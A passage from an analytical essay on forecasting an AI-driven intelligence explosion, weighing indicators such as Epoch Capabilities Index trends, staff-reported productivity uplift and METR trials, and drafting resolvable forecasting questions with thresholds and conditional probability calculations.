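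Even a real acceleration in revenue would have been weak evidence about research. Customers pay for what a model can do, whether people or AI improved it. Revenue can also jump because a product becomes popular, and it stalls when a company runs out of chips to serve its customers.

Todd also looked at the price of renting AI chips. If algorithms improve quickly while the supply of chips stays limited, each chip can do more valuable work and should cost more to rent. Prices had been falling by about 30% a year, but rose 30% in the four months before he wrote. He could not rule out that the rise came from a temporary surge in demand for coding agents, which would raise prices whether or not AI was improving itself.

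Companies' spending on AI for their own researchers is a more direct measure. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) cites OpenAI's figures for the tenth of its researchers who use AI most. Their use of internal coding agents rose from around $1,000 a day at the start of the summer to over $7,000 by the end of August. OpenAI published this in September, so outsiders had about two months' notice. The figures show that researchers found the agents worth using, but not how much research the spending produced.

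### What staff said about their own productivity

The uplift that Anthropic's staff reported rose from 1.25 in September 2025 to 2 in February 2026, 4 in April and later about 12.

Few outsiders believed these numbers. One reader of wunan's post replied that they basically didn't believe the February figure. Todd preferred Greenblatt's estimate of 1.6 to the reported 4 in April, and calculated that the lower figure would speed up AI progress by only about 1.2 times. With the AI Futures Project's default settings, takeoff would then have been about two years away.

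The main reason for doubt was a randomised trial that METR ran in 2025. Experienced open-source developers worked on real tasks, each randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. They took 19% longer when AI was allowed, yet afterwards they believed it had cut their time by 20%. They thought they were working 1.25 times as fast as without it, but they were working 0.84 times as fast, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5.

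Exaggeration by a constant factor like this raises an indicator's level but doesn't change its growth rate. Dividing the staff reports by 1.5 turns 4 into 2.7 and 12 into 8, which is still a threefold increase. The 2.7 is close to the 2.5 that Thomas Kwa, in his July note for METR, derived from Anthropic's code output. Sceptics had good reason to discount each report, but that was no reason to ignore how quickly the reported figures were rising.

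The growth is meaningful only if each survey asks the same question, and Anthropic's surveys may not have done this. In a survey of technical workers, METR (2026) found a median reported gain of 3 times in speed but only 1.4 to 2 times in the value of people's work. Switching the question from value to speed could therefore have raised the answer by half or more. With fixed wording, METR's respondents put the gain in value at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and expected 2.5 times for March 2027. This rise is clear but far slower than the one at Anthropic.

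The speed-ups of 1.04 to 1.2 that Kokotajlo took into account came from METR's attempt to repeat this trial with newer models. METR concluded that AI now helped developers materially but that the method had become unreliable. Some developers refused to take part, or withheld the tasks on which they expected AI to help most, because they did not want to work without it. Others ran several agents at once, which made the time spent on a single task hard to interpret.

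A trial can miss most of the effect if developers keep out the tasks that AI speeds up most. Suppose AI makes half of a developer's work three times as fast and the other half 1.1 times as fast. The developer works about 1.6 times as fast overall, but a trial that excludes the first half will measure a speedup of only 1.1 times. By 2026, a low result was quite likely whether or not AI was greatly speeding up research, so such a result from the most rigorous method available had a likelihood ratio not far from 1.

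METR's May 2026 review criticised the staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report and pointed out that the company had counted one missing response as a negative one. METR said that, based on the evidence in the report alone, it would probably have disagreed that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low. It accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* noted that the case for that conclusion also relied substantially on non-public material, such as Anthropic's internal monitoring for signs of acceleration.

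Anthropic had cited this survey as reassurance that its model could not yet replace researchers. METR's objections apply equally to citing a staff survey as a warning. METR recommended surveying more people, offering finer-grained answer choices, changing the framing, and reporting other evidence that shows change sooner.

A comparison group would help too. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) surveyed Anthropic staff and other Americans who use AI at work about tasks well suited to AI. Among staff, 59% said such a task took a quarter of the time or less, compared with 26% of the others. Staff were only about 2.3 times as likely to report savings this large, because many people whose employers are not automating AI research report them too. Some of the difference must come from the kind of work Anthropic staff do and the models they can use.

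### Naam's sceptical case

*Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* (Naam, 2026), published six weeks before METR's assessment, makes the fullest argument that these indicators did not point to an explosion. Naam accepts that AI already helps to improve AI, but argues that the feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. In his view, real research is harder than benchmarks, returns diminish sharply, and companies need exponentially more resources just to keep up the pace. Naam, a technology writer who is usually an optimist, adds that he could be wrong and that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

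He states in a section heading that there are no signs of acceleration. That reasonably summarized the best public ECI scores that September, but it does not fit what METR found at Anthropic.

His main claim is about self-sustaining acceleration, which a doubled pace does not prove. The condition from Cunningham and colleagues offers a rough check. On their central estimates, research effort has to double with every 4.5 ECI points. Anthropic's index was rising by about 29 points a year after October 2025, so different estimates of labour uplift imply different shortfalls:

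| Estimate of labour uplift | Points needed to double it | How much stronger the loop would have to be |
|---|---|---|
| Staff reports: 1.25 to 12 over 29 points | 9 | 2 times |
| Implied by METR's findings, with Redwood Research's weights: 1 to 3.7 over 29 points | 15 | 3.4 times |
| Redwood Research's guess for Mythos: 1 to 1.55 over 16 points | 25 | 5.6 times |

The calculation treats AECI points as equal to ECI points and labour as all of research effort, which makes the loop look stronger than it is. The loop still falls short in every row, as Naam argued. But his factor of 5 to 10 fits only the lowest estimate of uplift, and METR's findings make that estimate less plausible for late 2026. And if software efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold, research effort needs to double only about every 10 points, and the staff reports would already meet the condition.

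In November, Naam reported a gap between benchmarks and companies' own data, and that gap is even wider for the best models. For the best models on 1 September, extrapolating METR's time horizon from ECI scores gives 26.7 hours at 80% success. OpenAI's data on real research tasks imply about 12 minutes, and Google's imply about 9. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolation predicted.

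These figures don't directly contradict METR's finding, because they cover two companies other than Anthropic, and an AI that often fails at long tasks can still save researchers a lot of time on short ones. Naam says it was irresponsible for Anthropic to have METR redact the most compelling evidence while announcing that it would soon reach its threshold. If Anthropic published the same measure of real tasks as OpenAI, readers could at least see whether it is as far ahead as its staff's reports suggest.

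### Extrapolating to a Superhuman AI Researcher

Lifland and colleagues extended several of these trends to estimate when a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) will arrive:

| What they extrapolated | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
| Research taste, at the recent pace of progress | July or September 2027, depending on the treatment of uncertainty |
| Research uplift gained per ECI point, assuming no meaningful automation a year earlier | July 2027 |
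| The same, taking staff reports as accurate | December 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's research at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Labour uplift reported by staff | Mid-2028 |

Staff reports give the latest date, even though people suspect them of exaggeration. Exaggeration has little effect on an exponential extrapolation. If uplift doubles every three and a half months, overstating it by a factor of 1.5 brings the date forward by only two months. An error in the growth rate matters much more. Lengthening the doubling time to five months would increase the time from November 2026 to SAR from 19 months to 27, moving its arrival from mid-2028 to early 2029.

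The dates fall within about a year of each other, but this agreement is less reassuring than it seems because all the methods use data from the same company over roughly the same months and assume that the trend continues. If Anthropic's progress since October 2025 came partly from a one-off improvement in training, most of the dates would be too early. They could also all be too late, because the simple extrapolations leave out any further speed-up from automation. The group's full model includes that speed-up and gives a median of February 2027 when restricted to cases that match METR's estimate for November.

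### A ranking

This table ranks the indicators by how useful they would have been to an outsider before November 2026. The likelihood ratios are rough judgements made with hindsight.

| Rank | Indicator | When it moved | Public at the time? | What else could have moved it | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Slope of Anthropic's own ECI scores | February to June 2026, unsteadily | Yes, except for internal models | Late gains from reasoning training; a larger model | 2 to 3 |
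| 2 | Growth in staff-reported uplift | February to April 2026 | Partly, often without the question | New wording; enthusiasm | About 2 |
| 3 | Research done with only high-level supervision | March to August 2026 | From September | Less checking; extra low-value work | About 2 |
| 4 | METR's time horizon | Slightly, in February 2026 | Yes, until the tasks ran out | Uneven difficulty of tasks | 1 to 1.5 |
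| 5 | Company revenue | Early 2026 | Yes | Popular products; a change in which company is largest | A little over 1 |
| 6 | RE-Bench and similar tests | 2025 | Yes | Ordinary progress | About 1 |
| 7 | Best ECI score from any company | Hardly at all by July 2026 | Yes | Other companies' progress | Slightly below 1 |

The ranking is based on one episode at one company. It is also partly circular, because METR's public estimate of the acceleration comes mainly from Anthropic's version of the ECI, so that index was bound to agree with the outcome. METR could not publish most of the evidence it found most informative, and the best leading indicator may be among the redacted data. If nostalgebraist is right about reasoning training, much of the rise in Anthropic's scores did not come from AI improving itself, and the table's top indicator should rank several places lower.

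## A worked set of questions for one claim

The claim "Automated AI research will set off an intelligence explosion by the end of 2028" combines a cause, an effect and a date, so no single question can settle it. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Issue Decomposition* (2022) describes a way to split up a broad issue like this. The forecaster lists the issue's drivers, finds a signal for each (a metric or event that shows which way the driver is moving), writes questions about the signals and then combines the forecasts.

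If the claim is true, AI should take over most AI research and researchers should get far more done. Models should improve faster, the improvement should keep speeding up, and people outside AI companies should eventually notice. Each of the five questions below covers one of these predictions. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) argue in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that several imperfect signals are worth more than any single definitive metric.

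All five questions use Coordinated Universal Time, and a named person with no stake in the answer applies the criteria to each. "Evaluator" means METR or a government AI institute with access to the company's internal data. The questions resolve on what happens, whether or not anyone slows AI down. Linford (2026) reports in *Anthropic slows its next AI as calls to pace AI converge* that OpenAI and Britain's prime minister followed Anthropic's lead, so a separate question should cover whether a slowdown of at least 60 days took place.

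### Research automation

> Will AI complete at least 90% of Anthropic's internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision in any month before January 2028?

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Criteria | A published monthly share of 90% or more, under Anthropic's September 2026 definitions, which the question reproduces in full |
| Source | Anthropic's reports, or an evaluator's figure if the two differ |
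| Fallback | An evaluator's figure alone; annul if nobody publishes a share for any month from July to December 2027 |
| Deadline | Publication before 1 April 2028 |
| Odd cases | A new definition counts only if it puts the August 2026 share between 21% and 31%; a range resolves at its midpoint; shares of code do not count |

Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners should revisit their assumptions once AI substantially automates more than 50% of AI research. That threshold is sensible for planning but too low here. A straight line through Anthropic's figures of 1% in March 2026 and 26% in August passes 50% in January 2027, and many sceptics would expect that too. The same line reaches 90% in September 2027, but AI would have to learn the parts of research it now does badly to keep up with it.

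There is some evidence about which parts those are. Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, with about as much context as a new employee would get. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the best models did well at coding and data analysis but fell short at designing informative experiments and interpreting results. In a later round, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that no model met Epoch AI's standard for an employee, not even the two at the top of its capabilities index.

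The clairvoyant can answer this question by looking up a number. The question's main weakness is a trivial pathway, since Anthropic could raise the share by checking AI's work less.

### Labour uplift, a draft that fails

> Will Anthropic's staff report a median productivity uplift of at least 10 before 1 January 2028?

The clairvoyant would ask whether "productivity" means speed, value or the number of tasks, and which staff count. The threshold is also badly set, because staff have already informally reported an uplift of about 12. Even with better wording, the answer would depend on a survey, and METR has found it difficult to get calibrated answers to such surveys. The repair is to define the quantity and change the source:

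> Will an evaluator estimate that AI multiplied the effective work of Anthropic's researchers by at least 10 over some period of three months or more ending before 1 January 2028?

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Criteria | A central estimate of serial acceleration: how many times faster all research staff would have to think, talk and work without AI to achieve as much as they do with it |
| Source | The evaluator's published report, which must use evidence beyond staff surveys |
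| Fallback | A statement that the uplift is above or below 10; annul if no evaluator publishes an estimate covering any part of the second half of 2027 |
| Deadline | Publication before 1 July 2028 |
| Odd cases | If Anthropic redacts the number, the evaluator's statement about which side of 10 it falls on is enough; if evaluators disagree, METR's estimate decides |

With Redwood Research's weights, an uplift of 10 makes AI progress about 2.7 times as fast. METR's findings implied an uplift of only about 3.7 in late 2026, so the uplift would have to rise a lot for the question to resolve Yes. The repaired question passes the clairvoyance test, but an evaluator still has to turn a thought experiment into a number, and two careful evaluators could easily get 7 and 13 from the same data.

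### Measured acceleration and its threshold

The third question uses the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on 9 November 2026, and no later model had clearly beaten it by early December. The old trend was 14 points a year, and the end of 2027 is 1.14 years after the record:

expected record = 174 + multiple of the old pace × 14 × 1.14

This gives about 190 at the old pace, 206 at twice the pace and 222 at three times.

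Starting from the record of 174 may be too generous. Epoch AI's trend line stood at 168 that week, and 174 was at the top of its 90% prediction interval. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, call the score "just one data point". Starting from the trend line instead lowers all three predictions by 6 points, to 184, 200 and 216.

A common mistake is to set the threshold at 206 because a doubling predicts 206. If the pace did exactly double, the record would then be as likely to miss the threshold as to reach it. Suppose the final record typically differs from each prediction by 5 points (one standard deviation), which is somewhat more than the scatter around Epoch AI's trend. The chance of a Yes is then:

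| Threshold | Old pace | Twice the pace | Three times the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 190 | 50% | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| 198 | 5% | 95% | Over 99% |
| 206 | Under 1% | 50% | Over 99% |
| 214 | Under 1% | 5% | 95% |

The best threshold for separating the old pace from a doubling is 198, halfway between the values expected under each, and the best for separating a doubling from a tripling is 214. The question below uses 198 because it is about whether progress has sped up at all. The next question covers further acceleration. If 174 was partly luck and doubling the pace leads only to 200, the chance of a Yes is still about two in three.

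A Yes would not show that progress was still accelerating. Anthropic's best score has risen by about 24 points a year since September 2025, 1.9 times its earlier rate. Continuing at the same 24-point pace would take the record to about 202.

> Will an AI model released before 1 January 2028 reach 198 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, on its November 2026 scale?

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Criteria | The model scores at least as far above Claude Fable 5.2 as Claude Fable 5.2 scores above GPT-5, with all three scores from the same version of the index |
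| Source | Epoch AI's general index on 1 April 2028, or earlier if a model meets the criteria for 60 days in a row |
| Fallback | A new calculation from Epoch AI's last public data, using its published method |
| Deadline | Release before 1 January 2028 |
| Odd cases | Scores for a single field, such as mathematics, do not count; unreleased models do not count; if Epoch AI changes its method and the answer depends on the change, the November 2026 method decides; annul if the best model has no score because the tests are too easy |

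The criteria compare two gaps between scores, rather than relying on a fixed score of 198, because the scale may change. Epoch AI sets it so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, and it may revisit those anchors. Fable 5.2's score of 174 is 24 points above GPT-5's, and 198 is another 24 points higher, so the threshold can be defined as a score as far above Fable 5.2 as Fable 5.2 is above GPT-5. If a future version put GPT-5 at 100 and Fable 5.2 at 160, the threshold would become 220. When the index began, five points roughly matched a doubling of METR's time horizon, so a 24-point gap would have meant nearly five doublings.

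Comparing scores from the same version also keeps small revisions from distorting the comparison. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gave GPT-6 Astra a score of 166, which had become 169 by 23 October. Epoch AI then switched to a Bayesian method because its estimates of uncertainty are better justified (Barry, 2026, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*). The switch moved the scores of stronger models by about one point on average.

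The gaps don't protect against a change in how far apart the index places models. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) built a different capability index to measure AI prices and removed benchmarks that models might have seen in training. The models' ranking hardly changed, but the estimated fall in prices changed by 0.49 log points a year, compared with a total fall of 0.73.

*Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (Tim H, 2026) describes a similar problem with perfect scores. The method treats a score of 100% as 99.9%. Using Epoch AI's difficulty and slope for the reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI, a score of 99.9% corresponds to an index value of about 178. Treating a perfect score as 99% would lower that to about 167. Other benchmarks dilute the effect, but it grows as models master more tests. The criteria therefore name the November 2026 method.

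The rule about easy tests matters for the same reason. Epoch AI scores a model only if at least four of its benchmark results fall between 10% and 90%. An extremely capable model could score above 90% on too many benchmarks to qualify, and the question would resolve No just when the claim was most likely to be true.

Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) offers another composite index. That index could help a resolver check that a recalculated ECI includes the strongest models, but it uses a different scale, so the figure of 198 doesn't apply to it.

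### Continued acceleration

> Will the record on the Epoch Capabilities Index rise at least 1.5 times as much in 2028 as in 2027?

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Criteria | The gain in 2028 is at least 1.5 times the gain in 2027, and is also larger than the gap between GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5.2 |
| Source | The index on 1 April 2029, using the best models released by the end of 2026, 2027 and 2028 |
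| Fallback | The same recalculation as for the previous question |
| Deadline | Release before 1 January 2029 |
| Odd cases | The same as for the previous question |

The first draft of the question used only the ratio, so it could have resolved yes without any real acceleration. For example, if the record rose 8 points in a bad 2027 and 14 in an ordinary 2028, the ratio would be 1.75. The second condition prevents this kind of false positive.

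The factor of 1.5 allows for noise. If the underlying pace is 28 points in both years but the best model at the end of 2027 scores 5 points too low, the measured gains will be 23 and 33 points, a ratio of 1.43. With a threshold of 1.25, that would count as acceleration. If the gain in 2027 is 28 points, a Yes requires a gain of 42 in 2028.

The clairvoyant needs at most five scores: the record at the end of each of the three years, and the scores of GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5.2. But the question doesn't specify a cause, so a sudden increase in chip supply could also lead to a Yes.

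### An effect outside AI companies

> Will GDP per hour worked grow by at least 4% in one calendar year, before the end of 2030, in at least three of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan and the United Kingdom?

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Criteria | Growth after inflation of 4% or more in the same year, with GDP that year above its previous peak in each country counted |
| Source | The OECD's productivity database on 1 October 2031 |
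| Fallback | Official national figures for GDP and hours worked |
| Deadline | Calendar years up to and including 2030 |
| Odd cases | Later revisions do not count; if the OECD has no figure for a country, the national figure replaces it |

The question excludes the United States because the sales of American AI companies count towards American productivity, which would give the question a trivial pathway. None of the six countries it covers depends on a leading AI company for much of its output. Their productivity has typically grown by about 1% a year or less in recent decades, so 4% growth would be a dramatic change.

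Productivity can also jump in a recession, when employers lay off their least productive workers first. The GDP condition excludes that case and most of the recovery afterwards.

The deadline is two years later than the one in the claim because firms need time to adopt new technology. Even so, a No would be weak evidence against an intelligence explosion. Sarma and colleagues separate capability, deployment and the transformation of society, and progress can stall between any two of them.

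### Combining the forecasts

In a conditional tree, each probability depends on the answers before it. The numbers here are illustrative and assume that nobody annuls a question. Suppose research automation has a 40% chance of resolving Yes. Labour uplift then has a 60% chance if it does and 10% if it doesn't, which gives four branches:

| Research automation | Labour uplift | Chance of this branch | Chance of measured acceleration |
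|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 24% | 85% |
| Yes | No | 16% | 50% |
| No | Yes | 6% | 70% |
| No | No | 54% | 35% |

Suppose also that continued acceleration has a 40% chance if all three earlier answers are Yes, and 10% otherwise. The chance that all four resolve Yes is

0.40 × 0.60 × 0.85 × 0.40 ≈ 8.2%

This is the closest the set comes to a probability for the original claim. The fifth question concerns a consequence of an explosion. If it has a 35% chance of resolving Yes given that the other four do, the chance that all five resolve Yes is about 3%.

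A forecaster who asked about each question separately would get different inputs. Across all the branches, the probabilities of a Yes are 40% for research automation, 30% for labour uplift, 52% for measured acceleration and 16% for continued acceleration. Multiplying them gives

0.40 × 0.30 × 0.52 × 0.16 ≈ 1.0%

Multiplying these figures gives a result eight times too low because it treats the questions as independent. If AI automates research, the other answers are more likely to be Yes. The same mistake can make almost any claim look improbable if the claim is broken into enough steps.

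If a model passes the ECI threshold in the autumn of 2027 while the other questions are still open, the chance of four Yes answers rises from 8.2% to about 16%. A No would have reduced it to zero. The new figure is the original chance of four Yes answers divided by the overall chance of measured acceleration, or 8.2 / 51.5. Replacing the 85% with 100% would give only 9.6%, because it ignores that the result is also evidence that AI has automated research and raised researchers' output.

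### Finding the question that divides two people

Two people who disagree about the claim may agree on most of these questions. nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic's models began improving faster because training them to reason paid off later than it did at OpenAI. Someone else may think AI's own research is responsible and expect the acceleration to continue. Both should expect the record to pass 198, because even a one-time speedup leaves models improving at the faster pace.

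To find a better question, they can look for a case where their explanations predict different results. OpenAI's models had their jump in 2024. If reasoning explains both jumps, OpenAI's best score should keep rising by about 14 points a year. If AI's research is responsible, the rise should speed up again, perhaps to 28 points a year. The midpoint is 21, so they could ask whether OpenAI's best ECI score will rise by at least 21 points in 2027.

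Each person then writes down a probability for every candidate question. These forecasts are invented:

| Question | One-off jump | AI-driven | Squared gap | Answer due by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI gains 21 points in 2027 | 10% | 65% | 0.30 | April 2028 |
| Continued acceleration | 8% | 45% | 0.14 | April 2029 |
| Labour uplift | 10% | 40% | 0.09 | July 2028 |
| Research automation | 30% | 55% | 0.06 | April 2028 |
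| Effect outside AI companies | 3% | 20% | 0.03 | October 2031 |
| Measured acceleration | 80% | 95% | 0.02 | April 2028 |

Each person expects to beat the other's Brier score by the square of the gap between their probabilities. The OpenAI question has the largest gap and is among the first to resolve, so it is the clear choice. When the question with the largest gap resolves late, dividing each question's squared gap by the years until it resolves gives a rough ranking.

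Shortening the deadline to six months makes the two explanations harder to tell apart. They predict gains of 7 and 14 points over that period, and a difference of 7 is not much larger than the noise in the scores.

Before the question opens, both people should also write down how each answer would change their minds. On these forecasts, someone who started with equal odds on the two explanations should give the AI-driven one 87% after a Yes and 28% after a No. If either person would explain away the result, perhaps by saying that OpenAI had found another new training method, their forecasts differed for some reason other than the disagreement they wanted to settle.

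### A checklist for someone else's question

1. Does the title match the criteria, including the deadline?
2. Could a clairvoyant with no judgement find the answer without asking what a word means?
3. Which quantity does the question measure, and is it the one in the original claim?
4. Do believers and sceptics give clearly different probabilities?
5. Does the threshold fall between their predictions, and did the writer check the latest record?
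6. If the question is about acceleration, does it give a unit, a baseline period and a multiple?
7. What is the easiest way to get a Yes if the claim is false, or a No if it is true?
8. Who publishes the source, could they change or stop it, and what replaces it?
9. What happens if someone rescales the index or redefines the measure?
10. Does missing evidence lead to a No or an annulment, and does that rule favour one answer?
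11. Who resolves the question, what do they stand to gain, and who takes over if they leave?
12. What happens if companies or governments deliberately slow AI down?
13. Is the forecast a probability, a share of votes or a conditional probability, and will readers know which?
14. When will the answer arrive, and whose mind or decision could it still change?
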